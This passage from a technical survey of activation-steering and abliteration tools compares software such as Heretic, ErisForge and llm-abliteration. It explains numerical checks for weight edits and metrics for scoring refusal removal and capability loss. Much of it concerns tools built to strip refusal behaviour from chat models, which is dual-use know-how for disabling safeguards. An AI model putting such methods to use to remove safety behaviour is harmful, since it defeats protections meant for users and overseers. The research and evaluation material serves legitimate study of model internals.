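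These calls don't guarantee that the saved model matches the one the user tested. In his post, Villosio loads a saved model with the standard Hugging Face loader, which doesn't include ErisForge's wrappers, so the edit has to be in the ordinary weights. But ordinary weights can't exactly reproduce ablation in a limited range of layers. A model that runs with a few wrapped layers and a model saved with the same direction should therefore count as two interventions until a test on the same neutral prompts shows that their token scores agree.

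The post and the README also differ in details. The main class is `Forge` in one and `ErisForge` in the other, the scorer is in a different module, and `save_model` takes the model's architecture in the post but not in the README. The package page for *ErisForge* 1.1.0 repeats the README, including an example that uses `AblationDecoderLayer` without importing it. These differences mostly cause visible errors, which can be resolved by checking the function definitions in the installed version.

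### Numerical tests for any edit

A model with a faulty edit usually still produces fluent text, so reading a few answers is a poor check. Numerical tests on a handful of neutral prompts find more errors and take only minutes.

The simplest test of the software is to set the edit's strength to zero. The user records the model's token scores without the edit, then attaches it at strength 0 and runs the same prompts again. Adding zero times the direction leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the scores should be identical. If they differ, the software is changing something besides the edit, such as the weights, the number format or the order of the outputs. A hook that never runs also passes this test.

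The user should therefore also ablate the direction at full strength and measure what remains along r. This measurement should be made outside the editing function, where the next layer reads the stream, because the program may calculate the edit correctly and then discard the result. The component should fall from 4.8 to 0 for the example activation, and to 0 for every token of every text in the batch, apart from rounding errors. To test activation addition in the same way, the user should subtract the original activation from the edited one and check that the difference is the intended vector.

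A strength of 2 reveals edits that run twice. This happens easily in an interactive notebook, where running the same cell again attaches a second hook or puts a wrapper around the existing wrapper. The error doubles an addition, and it turns a half-strength ablation into one that leaves a quarter of the component. Full-strength ablation hides the error completely, because the second edit finds nothing left to remove. Dang and Ngo give the squared length of an activation after ablation at strength s as

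|h'|² = |h|² (1 − s(2 − s) cos²(h, r))

At s = 2, the edit changes the component from 4.8 to −4.8 and leaves the activation's length the same. Applying the edit again restores the original activation. If a strength of 2 leaves the token scores almost unchanged while full-strength ablation changes them, the edit is probably running twice.

After removing the edit, the user can run the prompts again and compare the scores with the first recording. This catches hooks and wrappers still in place.

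### Errors that go unnoticed

Some decoder layers return only the residual stream, and others return a tuple whose first item is the stream. Code written for tuples edits the first item. If the layer returns a plain array, that item is the first text in the batch, so the code edits only that text. A test with one prompt would miss this error, but measuring how much of the removed direction remains for two different prompts in one batch would reveal it.

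Many layers in vLLM instead return the latest MLP output and the rest of the stream separately, and the residual stream is their sum. Suppose a layer returns the stream (4, 3, 2) as (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 2). Ablating only the first part removes 2.2 of the 4.8 units along r and leaves 2.6. Activation addition would work correctly on either part because it changes the sum by the same amount, so its success doesn't show that ablation works in the same software. Ablation can be tested by adding the two parts together and measuring the sum's component along r.

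**Padding.** To process texts of different lengths together, a program fills up the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If this padding comes at the end, code that records the last position stores the activation of a padding token instead of the short text's last real token. An average over all positions also includes the padding. If the formal prompts are mostly longer than the casual ones, the casual average contains more padding, and the direction partly represents length. To test for this, the user runs each prompt alone and then in a padded batch, and checks that the recorded activations agree.

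With caching, after the first pass the array contains only the newest token, at position 0. Code meant to edit the first four tokens of the prompt may then also edit every token of the answer. To prevent this, the program has to count positions from the start of the text, not from the start of the array.

The cache can also contain results from before the edit. If a user switches on an edit at layer 10 in the middle of a conversation, the cache for later layers still holds values calculated from unedited activations. The same can happen when an engine reuses the cache for a shared opening, such as a system prompt, between edited and unedited requests. In both cases, the answer comes from a mixture of the edited and unedited models. A user can test for this by processing the same text once with the cache and once from the beginning without it, then comparing the token scores.

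**Layer numbering.** Programs usually count layers from zero, so `layers[10]` in the pseudocode is the eleventh layer, and `model.layers.15` in SDialog is the sixteenth. Hugging Face models can return a list of activations, but its first entry is the embeddings, so entry 10 is the input of `layers[10]`, not its output. The last entry has usually also passed through the final normalisation, so it isn't the raw residual stream. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar directions, so an edit that is off by one layer may only look a bit weak. To catch this, the user can attach a recording hook to the layer being edited and check that its values match those used to estimate the direction. For a range of layers, a counter in the editing function shows how many layers it changes.

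**Numerical precision.** Many programs run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even numbers, so adding 0.9 to a vector entry of 300 leaves it at 300. This especially affects late layers, where the vectors are longer. Calculating the edit in 32-bit numbers makes the dot product more accurate, but the program still rounds the result when adding it back to the 16-bit stream. To check how much rounding matters, the user can rerun a few prompts with the whole model in 32-bit format.

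Rounding also limits how closely two implementations can agree. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that when Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, ran in half precision, its token scores differed from those of the default version, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. A tiny error can lead the model to select a different expert, which makes the difference much larger. The strength-zero test should give identical scores within one implementation, but a comparison between two implementations needs a tolerance.

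Large models are often spread over several processors. If the direction is on one processor and the activation is on another, PyTorch normally stops with an error. If the surrounding code catches that error without reporting it and continues with the unedited activation, the edit fails silently. In engines where several processors hold copies of the same residual stream, the program also has to edit every copy, or the copies will no longer match. Developers can test for these problems by running a small model on one processor, running it again across two, and comparing both the token scores and the component that remains after ablation.

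## Which models, methods and behaviours the tools cover

Practitioners built FailSpy's abliterator, ErisForge, llm-abliteration and Heretic mainly to remove refusal, while researchers built general toolkits such as AI Steerability 360 and SDialog for any behaviour that a user can show with contrasting examples.

A difference in means needs only two sets of prompts, so a tool that accepts the user's own prompts can estimate a direction for formal tone as easily as one for refusal. llm-abliteration accepts them, and it can also add a direction instead of removing it. The scorer often limits a tool to refusal. Heretic, for example, chooses its settings automatically by counting refusals, and that count can't measure formality.

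In the table, a dash marks a detail that is unconfirmed.

| Tool | Behaviours | Add or remove | Run time or weights | Models | Built-in evaluation | Licence | Latest known version or year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centred on refusal** | | | | | | | |
| FailSpy's abliterator | Refusal, other features | Remove | Weights | Those TransformerLens supports | — | MIT | 2024 |
| ErisForge | Any, from two prompt sets | Both | Both | Many Hugging Face decoder models | Refusal phrases | MIT | 1.1.0 |
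| deccp | Refusal on topics censored in China | Remove | Weights | Qwen 2 Instruct | Hand-tested prompts | Apache 2.0 | One-off project |
| llm-abliteration | Any, from two prompt sets | Both | Weights | Dense, some mixture-of-experts | Outdated chat and comparison scripts | — | — |
| Heretic | Refusal | Remove | Weights | Most dense, some mixture-of-experts | Refusal phrases, KL divergence | AGPL-3.0 | 2.0 (2026) |
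| **General** | | | | | | | |
| AI Steerability 360 | Any | Add, plus other methods | Both | Hugging Face models | Tasks, metrics, benchmarks | Apache 2.0 | 2026 |
| SDialog | Any | Both | Run time | PyTorch models the user runs | Conversation metrics, judge models, tool-use checks | MIT | 2025 |
| EasySteer | Any | Add | Run time | Known decoder layers in vLLM | — | — | 2025 |
| TransformerLens | Any | Both | Run time | Those with an adapter | — | — | 3.0 (April 2026) |
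| EasyEdit2, Dialz | — | — | Run time | — | — | — | 2025 |

(A dense model uses all its weights for every token, unlike a mixture of experts.)

The entry for EasyEdit2 and Dialz is based on the survey by Miehling and colleagues, who class both as libraries for controlling a model's internal state. For a new project, it makes sense to check each tool's recent activity first. FailSpy's tool is one of the oldest here, with a repository created in May 2024 according to the index Ecosyste.ms. Heretic changes much faster. PyPI's *recent updates for heretic-llm* (2026) lists version 1.3.0 on 5 May 2026, and version 2.0 later changed the default method.

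### Are DECCP and llm-abliteration the same project?

The two names refer to different tools, although Young's 2025 comparison treats them as one. The original deccp comes from augmxnt's *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*. It is a proof of concept for one model family, with prompts that augmxnt checked by hand on Qwen2 7B Instruct. augmxnt describes it as a one-off and offers no support. Using it on another family requires adapting the code to that family's layers.

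llm-abliteration, by the developer jim-plus, handles several families. In this project, "deccp" is only the name of an optional set of extra prompts for Chinese models. Both projects descend from code by a developer called Sumandora, which may have contributed to the confusion. Young's reference for "DECCP" leads to jim-plus's repository, so his results under that name belong to llm-abliteration and show nothing about augmxnt's scripts.

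Nous Research has another copy, also called *llm-abliteration*, with much the same instructions but without the later support for mixture-of-experts models or the option to add a direction. Users who follow its instructions download jim-plus's version. The name "llm-abliteration" alone therefore doesn't identify which program someone ran.

### A coverage test on 16 models

In December 2025, Young published a test of the four refusal-centred tools on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. Heretic ran on all 16, llm-abliteration on 11, ErisForge on nine and FailSpy's abliterator on five. The percentages Young gives for these counts (100%, 69%, 56% and 31%) are not success rates, because the missing entries have different causes.

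| Tool | Ran | Failed | Not tested | Unsupported or incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heretic | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| llm-abliteration | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| ErisForge | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| FailSpy's abliterator | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

llm-abliteration has no recorded failures. If it had run on the four models that Young didn't try, its total would have been 15. ErisForge could have reached 12. Dividing by the number of attempts gives 11 of 11 and 9 of 12, but these figures aren't reliable success rates either, since nobody knows whether the untested models would have been harder.

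"Ran" also means only that the tool finished its work, not that the behaviour changed or that the model still worked well. Young measured refusals and KL divergence for Heretic on eight of the 16 models, and compared benchmark scores with the original model's on only three.

Young marks Heretic as successful on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a state-space model (a kind of recurrent model), and the other three tools as incompatible with it. But according to a copy of Heretic's instructions, the tool doesn't yet support state-space models or hybrids, which combine state-space layers with attention. Young may have used a different version from the one these instructions describe. Falcon-Mamba isn't among the eight models with published measurements, so his entry is weak evidence that Heretic can usefully edit this type of model. The evidence for hybrids is better, because in his 2026 study Young measured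 the results of using Heretic 2.0 on two Qwen models that alternate between linear and full attention.

FailSpy's count is low mostly because it depends on the TransformerLens library. Young, who used TransformerLens 1.14.0, reports that it didn't support ten of the 11 missing models. One of them was Zephyr 7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Another Mistral 7B model worked, so Zephyr probably failed because it wasn't on the library's list of accepted models, not because of its layers.

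The adapters in TransformerLens 3.0 could fill many of the gaps in Young's table, but they don't update FailSpy's code, which is two years older. Someone would have to check that that code runs with the new interface, then re-estimate the direction with the new loader.

The test covered no mixture-of-experts models and no models above 15 billion parameters. For a current model, a short trial with neutral prompts is more informative than any of the four totals.

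### One pass or many trials

A single-pass tool estimates a direction, applies the edit once and saves the result. With llm-abliteration, the user measures the directions at every layer, compares them, and writes a configuration file that states which layer supplies the direction for each edited layer. The program then carries out the edit. Projection against the baseline mean and norm preservation are separate options, both off by default, so users can test one refinement at a time, which was not possible in Young's comparison of bundled methods.

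An automated search repeats the edit with different settings and measures each result. Heretic counts the refusals that remain and measures the KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. Reducing one usually increases the other, because a stronger edit changes both the target behaviour and other answers more.

Suppose that a user wants a model to write less formally and a search tries four edits:

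| Trial | Formal answers out of 100 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.02 |
| B | 35 | 0.06 |
| C | 45 | 0.09 |
| D | 10 | 0.30 |

Trial B is better than C on both measures, so the search can discard C. None of the remaining trials is better than another on both measures, so they form what is called a Pareto front. A disturbs the model least, D changes the tone most, and B lies between them. Choosing one requires a rule, such as picking the trial with the fewest formal answers among those with a divergence of at most 0.1. This rule selects B, but a limit of 0.05 would select A, and a limit of 0.5 would select D.

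Young's 2026 study used a rule of this kind. Each search ran 100 trials, the first 30 with random settings. For the rest, the optimiser favoured values that were more typical of the better earlier trials than of the worse ones. Young limited the divergence to 0.1 and then checked other limits. Some of his conclusions about which releases were harder to edit changed with the limit, so a result from such a search needs to be reported with its selection rule.

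In the 2025 comparison, Young reports that llm-abliteration took about two minutes per model, while Heretic, which ran 50 trials, took 33 to 109 minutes. He used each tool's recommended settings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the editing method from that of the amount of computing. A user who tried 50 configurations of a single-pass tool by hand would also be running a search, but more slowly and with a less complete record.

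A search doesn't guarantee a small side effect. Across the eight models that Young measured, Heretic's selected edits had divergences from 0.043 to 1.646. He found a correlation of 0.87 between divergence and the number of refusals left, and took it as a sign that some models are harder to edit in both respects. Without the two models whose divergences exceed 1.6, the correlation in his figures falls to about 0.3, so the pattern is much less certain.

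The optimiser can also find edits that improve the score without changing the behaviour as intended. If the formality scorer only detects words such as "sincerely", the search will favour edits that suppress those words, even if the answers stay formal. More trials increase the chance of finding such an edit. The scorer has less influence on a single pass, but a poorly chosen layer can then go unnoticed.

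### Heretic 2.0 and edits without a direction

Earlier versions of Heretic searched for the best way to remove a direction. Version 2.0 still offers this, but its default method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), doesn't estimate a direction. Young describes it as fitting a separate change to each targeted weight matrix. The change should move the matrix's outputs on one set of prompts towards its outputs on a second set, while keeping its outputs on the second set the same.

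For example, suppose a matrix receives the input (1, 0, 0) for formal emails, (0, 1, 0) for formal reports and (0, 0, 1) for casual text. To resemble the casual output, the email output has to change by (−2, 0, 0) and the report output by (0, −2, 0). Adding a matrix with the columns (−2, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 0) to the weights makes both changes and leaves the casual output unchanged.

This change has rank two, since its columns point in two independent directions. Removing a single behaviour direction is a rank-one edit, so it can't make both changes exactly. Young's set-up uses a rank of 50, which gives ARA up to 50 times as many numbers to adjust as a rank-one edit.

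According to Young, ARA's developer argued that directional ablation works on older models but increasingly fails on the newest ones. One possible reason is that newer training spreads refusal over more directions or more parts of the network. Using ARA would not require locating these, as long as the outputs of the edited matrices differ when the model refuses. The developer's evidence came from a proposed code change, not a controlled study.

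In Young's comparison of five pairs of older and newer models, ARA lost less of its effect from the older model to the newer one than the directional methods did in some pairs, and about as much or more in others. Each result rests on one ARA run per model. The methods also differ in rank, objective and search space, so even a clear difference wouldn't show how many directions refusal occupies. The new default may work better because it is more flexible, but the published evidence doesn't yet show whether it does.

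ARA may also overfit. Young notes that it compares outputs with their nearest neighbours in the other set, which may tie the edit to the particular prompts. More adjustable parameters make overfitting easier. An outer search still chooses ARA's settings, so the prompts used to judge the trials can also influence the result.

ARA's bigger drawback for studying behaviour directions is that it doesn't produce a direction. Researchers therefore have no vector to compare with a topic direction, add with the opposite sign or remove at a single layer during a run. Directional methods remain better for testing whether a behaviour lines up with a direction.

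### An interactive study of one layer

SDialog records activations turn by turn and can edit the layer it records from, so it suits studies of how a component changes over a conversation and what removing it does. To study formality at one layer, for example, a researcher could hold a conversation with the unedited model, find the turns where the formality component rises, and repeat the conversation with that direction ablated.

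Burdisso and colleagues also built simulated users into SDialog, so researchers can run many similar conversations without typing them. Researchers can also make the edit depend on the conversation by combining the code that edits activations with an orchestrator, the toolkit's term for a component that monitors the dialogue and reacts to events.

Hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon can simulate the user or judge the answers. Burdisso and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both tasks when testing Qwen3 models on their own hardware.

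Their test did not involve steering, but it illustrates what the built-in evaluation can detect. In a simulated call centre, the model had to verify a customer's account before changing an address. The 14-billion-parameter version asked for verification in every conversation but followed the correct sequence of tool calls in only 56%. The 8-billion-parameter version asked in 97% and followed the sequence in 83%. A tone edit could cause a similar mismatch, where the answers read well but the tool calls are wrong. Checking the tool calls separately would reveal this.

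TransformerLens is the better choice for finding out whether attention or the MLP writes the formality component, because it can record their outputs separately.

### A comparison of several steering methods

AI Steerability 360 runs every method through a common interface, called a steering pipeline, and applies the same task and metrics to each. For example, a user can test whether a system prompt, a steering vector or both together make emails more formal. Separate programs might use different chat templates, answer lengths or sampling settings, any of which could change the results.

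The user would define the task with held-out email requests, one metric for formality and another for answer quality. They would then compare four pipelines: no steering, the prompt alone, the vector alone, and both. The toolkit can repeat each request to average out random variation from sampling and automatically try a range of steering strengths.

Miehling and colleagues demonstrate such a sweep on Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with PASTA, a method that makes the model attend more to chosen parts of the prompt. The task was following checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas. Strengths of about 10 to 15 worked best. Above that, the answers got worse and the model followed the instructions less well, so testing only one high strength would have made the method look less effective than it was.

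Combining PASTA with DeAL, which searches over possible continuations during generation, gave a better balance of truthful and informative answers on a truthfulness test than either method alone. This result comes from one small model and one task, but it's still a good reason to test combinations directly, because adding up the separate effects may not predict the joint one.

Even with a common interface, the same method name can refer to different procedures. Miehling and colleagues describe contrastive activation addition as adding the vector only after the user's prompt, as in the original work, but their example code sets the token scope to "all", which may include the prompt. Anyone comparing methods should record which tokens the vector is added to and the vector's length, as well as the method's name and strength.

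The toolkit's shared parts for activation steering currently support activation addition, its contrastive version and inference-time intervention, which steers selected attention heads. To compare these with directional ablation built from the same parts, the user would probably have to write the ablation operation, which takes a few lines of arithmetic but needs the numerical tests described earlier. The comparison may also favour the method with the longest search unless each method gets a similar number of trials.

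### An edit served to many users

A company that wants every answer in the same tone can load a merged model into an unmodified serving engine if the edit can be stored in ordinary weights. This avoids the slowdown and caching problems of run-time edits.

The choice changes if each user can select a tone. Suppose the service offers neutral, formal and casual answers from Qwen2.5 7B, whose weight files take 15.2 GB in Young's study. Keeping three complete models would require about 46 GB. A steering vector with 4,096 entries takes only 8 KB at 16 bits, so one model with two vectors needs hardly more memory than the model alone. EasySteer can apply a different vector to each request, though with the slowdown that Xu and colleagues measured.

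Separate adapters are a compromise between complete models and vectors, and they can make edits that a constant vector can't. However, the engine must support switching adapters between requests, and the company must test that each request gets the right one. For two fixed tones, adapters may be simpler than run-time steering, but vectors are more convenient if users can also adjust the strength.

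Licences matter more for a service than for a private experiment. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow a company to use modified code without publishing it. Heretic's developer, Weidmann, licenses it under AGPL-3.0, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to give its users the source code. This normally wouldn't affect a company that runs Heretic once and serves only the resulting model, but the original model's licence still applies to the edited weights. In his 2025 comparison, Young openly published edited weights only for some models with permissive licences, and offered the rest to verified researchers on request.

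## Measuring the intended effect and the damage

Testing an edit means measuring how much the targeted behaviour changed and what else changed with it. Both measurements are needed because a useless edit can do well on one of them. An edit of strength zero does no damage, and an edit that turns every answer into gibberish removes all refusals.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
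| Keyword count | Stock phrases | Refusals in other words, and helpful answers that contain a warning |
| Judge model | The meaning of the answer | Its own mistakes, especially on unusual text |
| Human labels | How readers understand the answer | Rare problems, because labelling is slow and samples are small |
| First-token KL divergence | Changes in how answers begin | Everything after the first token |
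| Whole-answer divergence | Changes in how probable the original model's answers are | Whether the new wording is any worse |
| Capability benchmark | Right and wrong answers on one task | Every skill outside the test |
| Coherence or fluency score | Broken or repetitive text | Fluent text that is wrong or off topic |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Excessive caution | Damage to the answers themselves |

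### What keyword counts pick up

Young's 2025 comparison counted a response as a refusal if it contained a listed phrase, such as "sorry", "as an AI", "illegal" or "unethical". This method counts an answer as a refusal even if it warns that something is illegal and then explains it anyway, and it misses polite refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

Young checked the list on 900 answers to harmful requests from six edited models, but did not state which tool had edited the models. The keywords labelled 72.2% of the answers as non-refusals, while a separately trained classifier labelled 95.7% that way. Most of the answers on which the two methods disagreed contained a disclaimer but still tried to respond, and Young counted these as non-refusals when he used the classifier. For one model, the keywords labelled half the answers as refusals and the classifier labelled none.

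Dropping general safety words such as "illegal" raised the keyword figure to 96.8%, close to the classifier's. But the published precision and recall imply that the shorter list flagged 29 answers as refusals and the classifier flagged 39, with only 11 in common, so similar refusal rates don't show that two scorers flag the same answers.

The result also depends on how much of each answer the scorer reads. Heretic searches the first 100 tokens for 33 phrases. In his 2026 study, Young compared this list with WildGuard, a judge model that labels refusals and harmful answers, on 972 harmful prompts per model. He had expected the keywords to find fewer refusals than the judge. An unreviewed practitioner report had described a case where keywords found 3–5 refusals per 100 prompts and a judge model found more than 33.

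Over the first 100 tokens, the average refusal rates from keyword matching and from the judge differed by 0.5 percentage points across 42 edited models. But the typical gap for a single model was 7 points, in either direction. Over full answers of up to 512 tokens, the keyword rate was 8.4 points higher than the judge's. All of this excess came from answers that reached the length limit, where the gap was 17.7 points. A long answer has more room for a warning, and keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if one listed phrase appears anywhere in it.

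### Cohen's kappa

Two scorers that label most answers as refusals will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the main part of Young's 2026 study, the keywords labelled 42.0% of the edited models' full answers as refusals, and WildGuard labelled 32.3%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, both would be "refusal" for 0.420 × 0.323 = 13.6% of answers and "no refusal" for 0.580 × 0.677 = 39.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 52.8%, allowing for rounding. The observed agreement was 71.8%, so

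κ = (0.718 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.40

For the original models, the scorers agreed on 91.7% of answers, against 69.8% by chance, and kappa was 0.73.

Kappa can be low even when scorers agree on most answers, if nearly all the labels are the same. This doesn't explain the drop from 0.73 to 0.40, because the labels were more evenly split after editing and the share of answers on which the scorers agreed also fell by 20 points. It does affect the results for eight edited models that other people had published. The scorers agreed on 79% of those models' answers, but kappa was only 0.18 because WildGuard labelled very few of them as refusals.

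An automated search that minimises keyword refusals relies on a signal that gets less trustworthy once the model has been edited.

### Judge models and human readers

On the 42 edited models, WildGuard agreed much better with a second judge model, Qwen3Guard (kappa 0.82). This is reassuring only if the two judges make different mistakes. WildGuard may also be less independent when judging two of the models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, because they come from the same developer and their training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard.

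Comparison with human labels is a better test. Young cites earlier work in which kappa with human labels was 0.37 for keywords, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for fine-tuned judge models. But nobody had validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models, and Young collected none himself, so his results show where the scorers disagree but not which one is right.

He suggests having people label 100 answers on which the scorers disagree, and 50 on which they agree, for each pair of older and newer models. If a scorer is wrong on about 10% of the disputed answers, a sample of 100 estimates that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The other 50 would help reveal mistakes that the scorers share. The labelling would take little work compared with the rest of such a study.

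Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge steered answers, with the same instructions as AxBench. They cite an AxBench check in which five people each rated 30 answers. Ratings correlated at 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. The judge therefore agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but a correlation this modest makes the score for any single answer unreliable.

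An answer correctly labelled as a non-refusal may still not comply with the request, so non-refusal and compliance need separate measurements. In Young's main study, WildGuard identified which of the edited models' answers were not refusals, and another classifier labelled 75.1% of these answers as harmful compliance. The rest could include evasive or useless answers.

### A small KL example

KL divergence compares the original model's probabilities P for the next token with the edited model's probabilities Q:

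D = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a user asks for 12 × 7 and the model can begin its answer with one of three words.

| First word | Original P | Edited Q | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.416 |
| It | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.086 |
| That | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |
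| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.220 |

The divergence is 0.22, above the limit of 0.1 that Arditi et al. and Young both used. But all three words can begin a correct answer, so the edit may have done no harm.

A second edit leaves the probabilities for the first token unchanged, so its first-token divergence is zero. But in the answer "The answer is 84.", it lowers the probability of "84" from 0.9 to 0.3. A whole-answer divergence detects this change. To compute it, the program feeds the original model's answer to both models, subtracts the edited model's log probability from the original's at every token, and averages the differences. If the answer has five tokens and only "84" is affected, the result is ln(0.9/0.3) / 5 = 0.22. This is the same number as before by coincidence, but the second edit has damaged the model's arithmetic.

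The whole-answer measure is also limited because it scores only text that the original model wrote. An edited model that answers equally well in different words gets a worse score. If the edited model tends to drift off topic in its own long answers, the measure may not show it.

### Three tools on an arithmetic test

Benchmarks measure directly whether a model still solves problems. Young's 2025 comparison has complete results for three tools on three models. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K's arithmetic word problems that each version solved. "DECCP" is Young's label for llm-abliteration.

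| Model | Original | Heretic | llm-abliteration | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |
| Mean change | — | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

Yi 1.5 9B accounts for 80% of Heretic's total loss. Without it, Heretic's mean change would be −2.31 points. The mean for llm-abliteration is close to zero partly because a gain of 1.51 points on Yi offsets losses of almost a point on each of the other models.

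Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 to 2.7 points, and the small differences between llm-abliteration and ErisForge are well within it. Heretic's 18.81-point loss on Yi is far outside it, although that result comes from a single run of the search. The mean change was less than one point for every tool on MMLU's academic questions and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

These scores don't show which tool offers the best trade-off, because Young gives refusal rates only for Heretic, in both the main results and the appendix. The 900 answers used to check the keywords don't help, since he doesn't say which tool edited the models that produced them. The other two edits may have changed refusal as much as Heretic's with less damage, or they may have barely changed the models. A fair comparison would adjust the tools until they had the same effect on refusal and then compare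 the damage, as Young recommends for future work.

Young also suggests that Yi's arithmetic score may have fallen because refusal and mathematical reasoning share parts of the network. This is possible, but the other two tools left the score almost unchanged. Until someone measures how much those two edits reduced refusal, the particular edit that Heretic's search selected explains the drop at least as well.

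### Low divergence and lost capability

In the 2025 comparison, the first-token divergences of Heretic's edits would have been a poor guide to these losses. Mistral had the highest divergence of the three models, 0.317, but lost only 0.15 points on GSM8K. Yi lost 18.81 points with a divergence of 0.248, and DeepSeek lost 4.47 points with a divergence of 0.043.

The 2026 study supports this with a larger sample. Young averaged the change on five benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and programming for 56 edited models. The rank correlation between this average and first-token divergence was −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24). For whole-answer divergence on harmless requests, it was −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24), so models whose answers diverged more from the original's tended to lose more capability.

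Most losses were small, and the average change for the 42 main edits ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. The two largest losses came from the control edit that corrected for the learned gains in post-norm models. It lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points for OLMo 2 32B and 21.4 points for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 53 points. Both edits had met the requirement that first-token divergence stay within 0.1.

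The study shows that an edit can stay under the limit and still do serious damage. It doesn't show that a divergence of 1.6 is as harmless as one of 0.05, because all 56 edits had been selected under that limit, and a narrow range of values tends to weaken a correlation. First-token divergence takes little compute to measure, so it is useful for discarding bad candidates during a search, but the selected edit still needs tests on whole answers.

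### Harmless requests and coherence

Young also measured refusals of 350 harmless requests, 250 of them from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. These refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 main edited models. For most users this is an improvement, so a large change on this measure isn't necessarily damage. A rise in these refusals after an edit meant to change only the tone would be damage.

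Simple checks for coherence detect only severe failures. The 2026 study flagged answers that were empty, repetitive or full of unprintable characters, which made up at most 0.6% of the answers from any original or main edited model. A judge model can also detect awkward phrasing. Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to disregard relevance when scoring fluency, so a well-written answer to the wrong question can get full marks. They therefore score relevance separately.

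### Measuring many side effects together

Yang and colleagues combine many of these measures in a test suite called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main task and the 0-to-2 score for a concept's presence follow AxBench.

Eleven other measures cover side effects, including fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmless requests. For each measure, the suite calculates how much worse the steered model is than the unsteered one and divides this by the measure's full range. It then averages the eleven results. For example, a fall in fluency from 2.0 to 1.6 on a scale of 0 to 2 counts as 0.20 before averaging, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55% counts as 0.05.

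Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. One of the strongest methods was the version of the prompt-imitating edit from *Steer Like the LLM* that acts on every layer. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting baseline without larger side effects.

An average of eleven measures depends on how much weight each one gets, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, prompting kept its position in more than 99.8% of cases for both models. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects would therefore do better to look at those results directly.

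The separate results also show patterns that are lost in the average. Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the particular concept interacted with the task, because a generic disturbance should have a similar effect in both directions. The methods ranked quite differently on refusal of harmless requests than on most other measures, so good results elsewhere don't make it safe to skip measuring such refusals.

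Testing in only one language can also hide damage. When a difference in means was added to Gemma 2 2B, the concept score rose by almost the same amount in English (0.314) as on average in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish (0.309). But relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much on average in those four languages as in English. Relevance fell by 0.606 points, compared with 0.265 in English, and fluency by 0.578, compared with 0.260.

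SteerScope's results cover only two models from one family, and none of the 23 methods is directional ablation. Most of the activation methods act at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. Differences between the two models' results may therefore come partly from the relative depth of the edit.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

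In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested directional ablation, affine ablation and three forms of activation addition on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The edits were meant to suppress refusal, hallucination or bias. They used 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, and after each edit they also tested the areas it was not meant to change.

Their measure of the intended effect, effectiveness, is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 0.50, while raising one from 0.40 to 0.50 counts as only 0.17. They measure side effects by entanglement, the root mean square change across all the other datasets.

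Suppose an edit changes four other scores by +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 and −0.10. The plain average is zero, so a composite like SteerScope's would show no damage. Entanglement is 0.10 because squaring removes the signs, so it measures how much the edit disturbed the model, for better or worse. A single change of 0.20 with the other three scores unchanged also gives 0.10, so neither summary can replace the separate results.

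All five methods had substantial side effects, and the best choice depended on the model and the target. Siu and colleagues report these extremes:

- Scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding sycophancy or not presenting itself as human, fell by up to 76%.
- Suppressing refusal often worsened judgements about everyday moral questions, by up to 26%.
- Steering against hallucination shifted which political statements models agreed with, from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, depending on the model.

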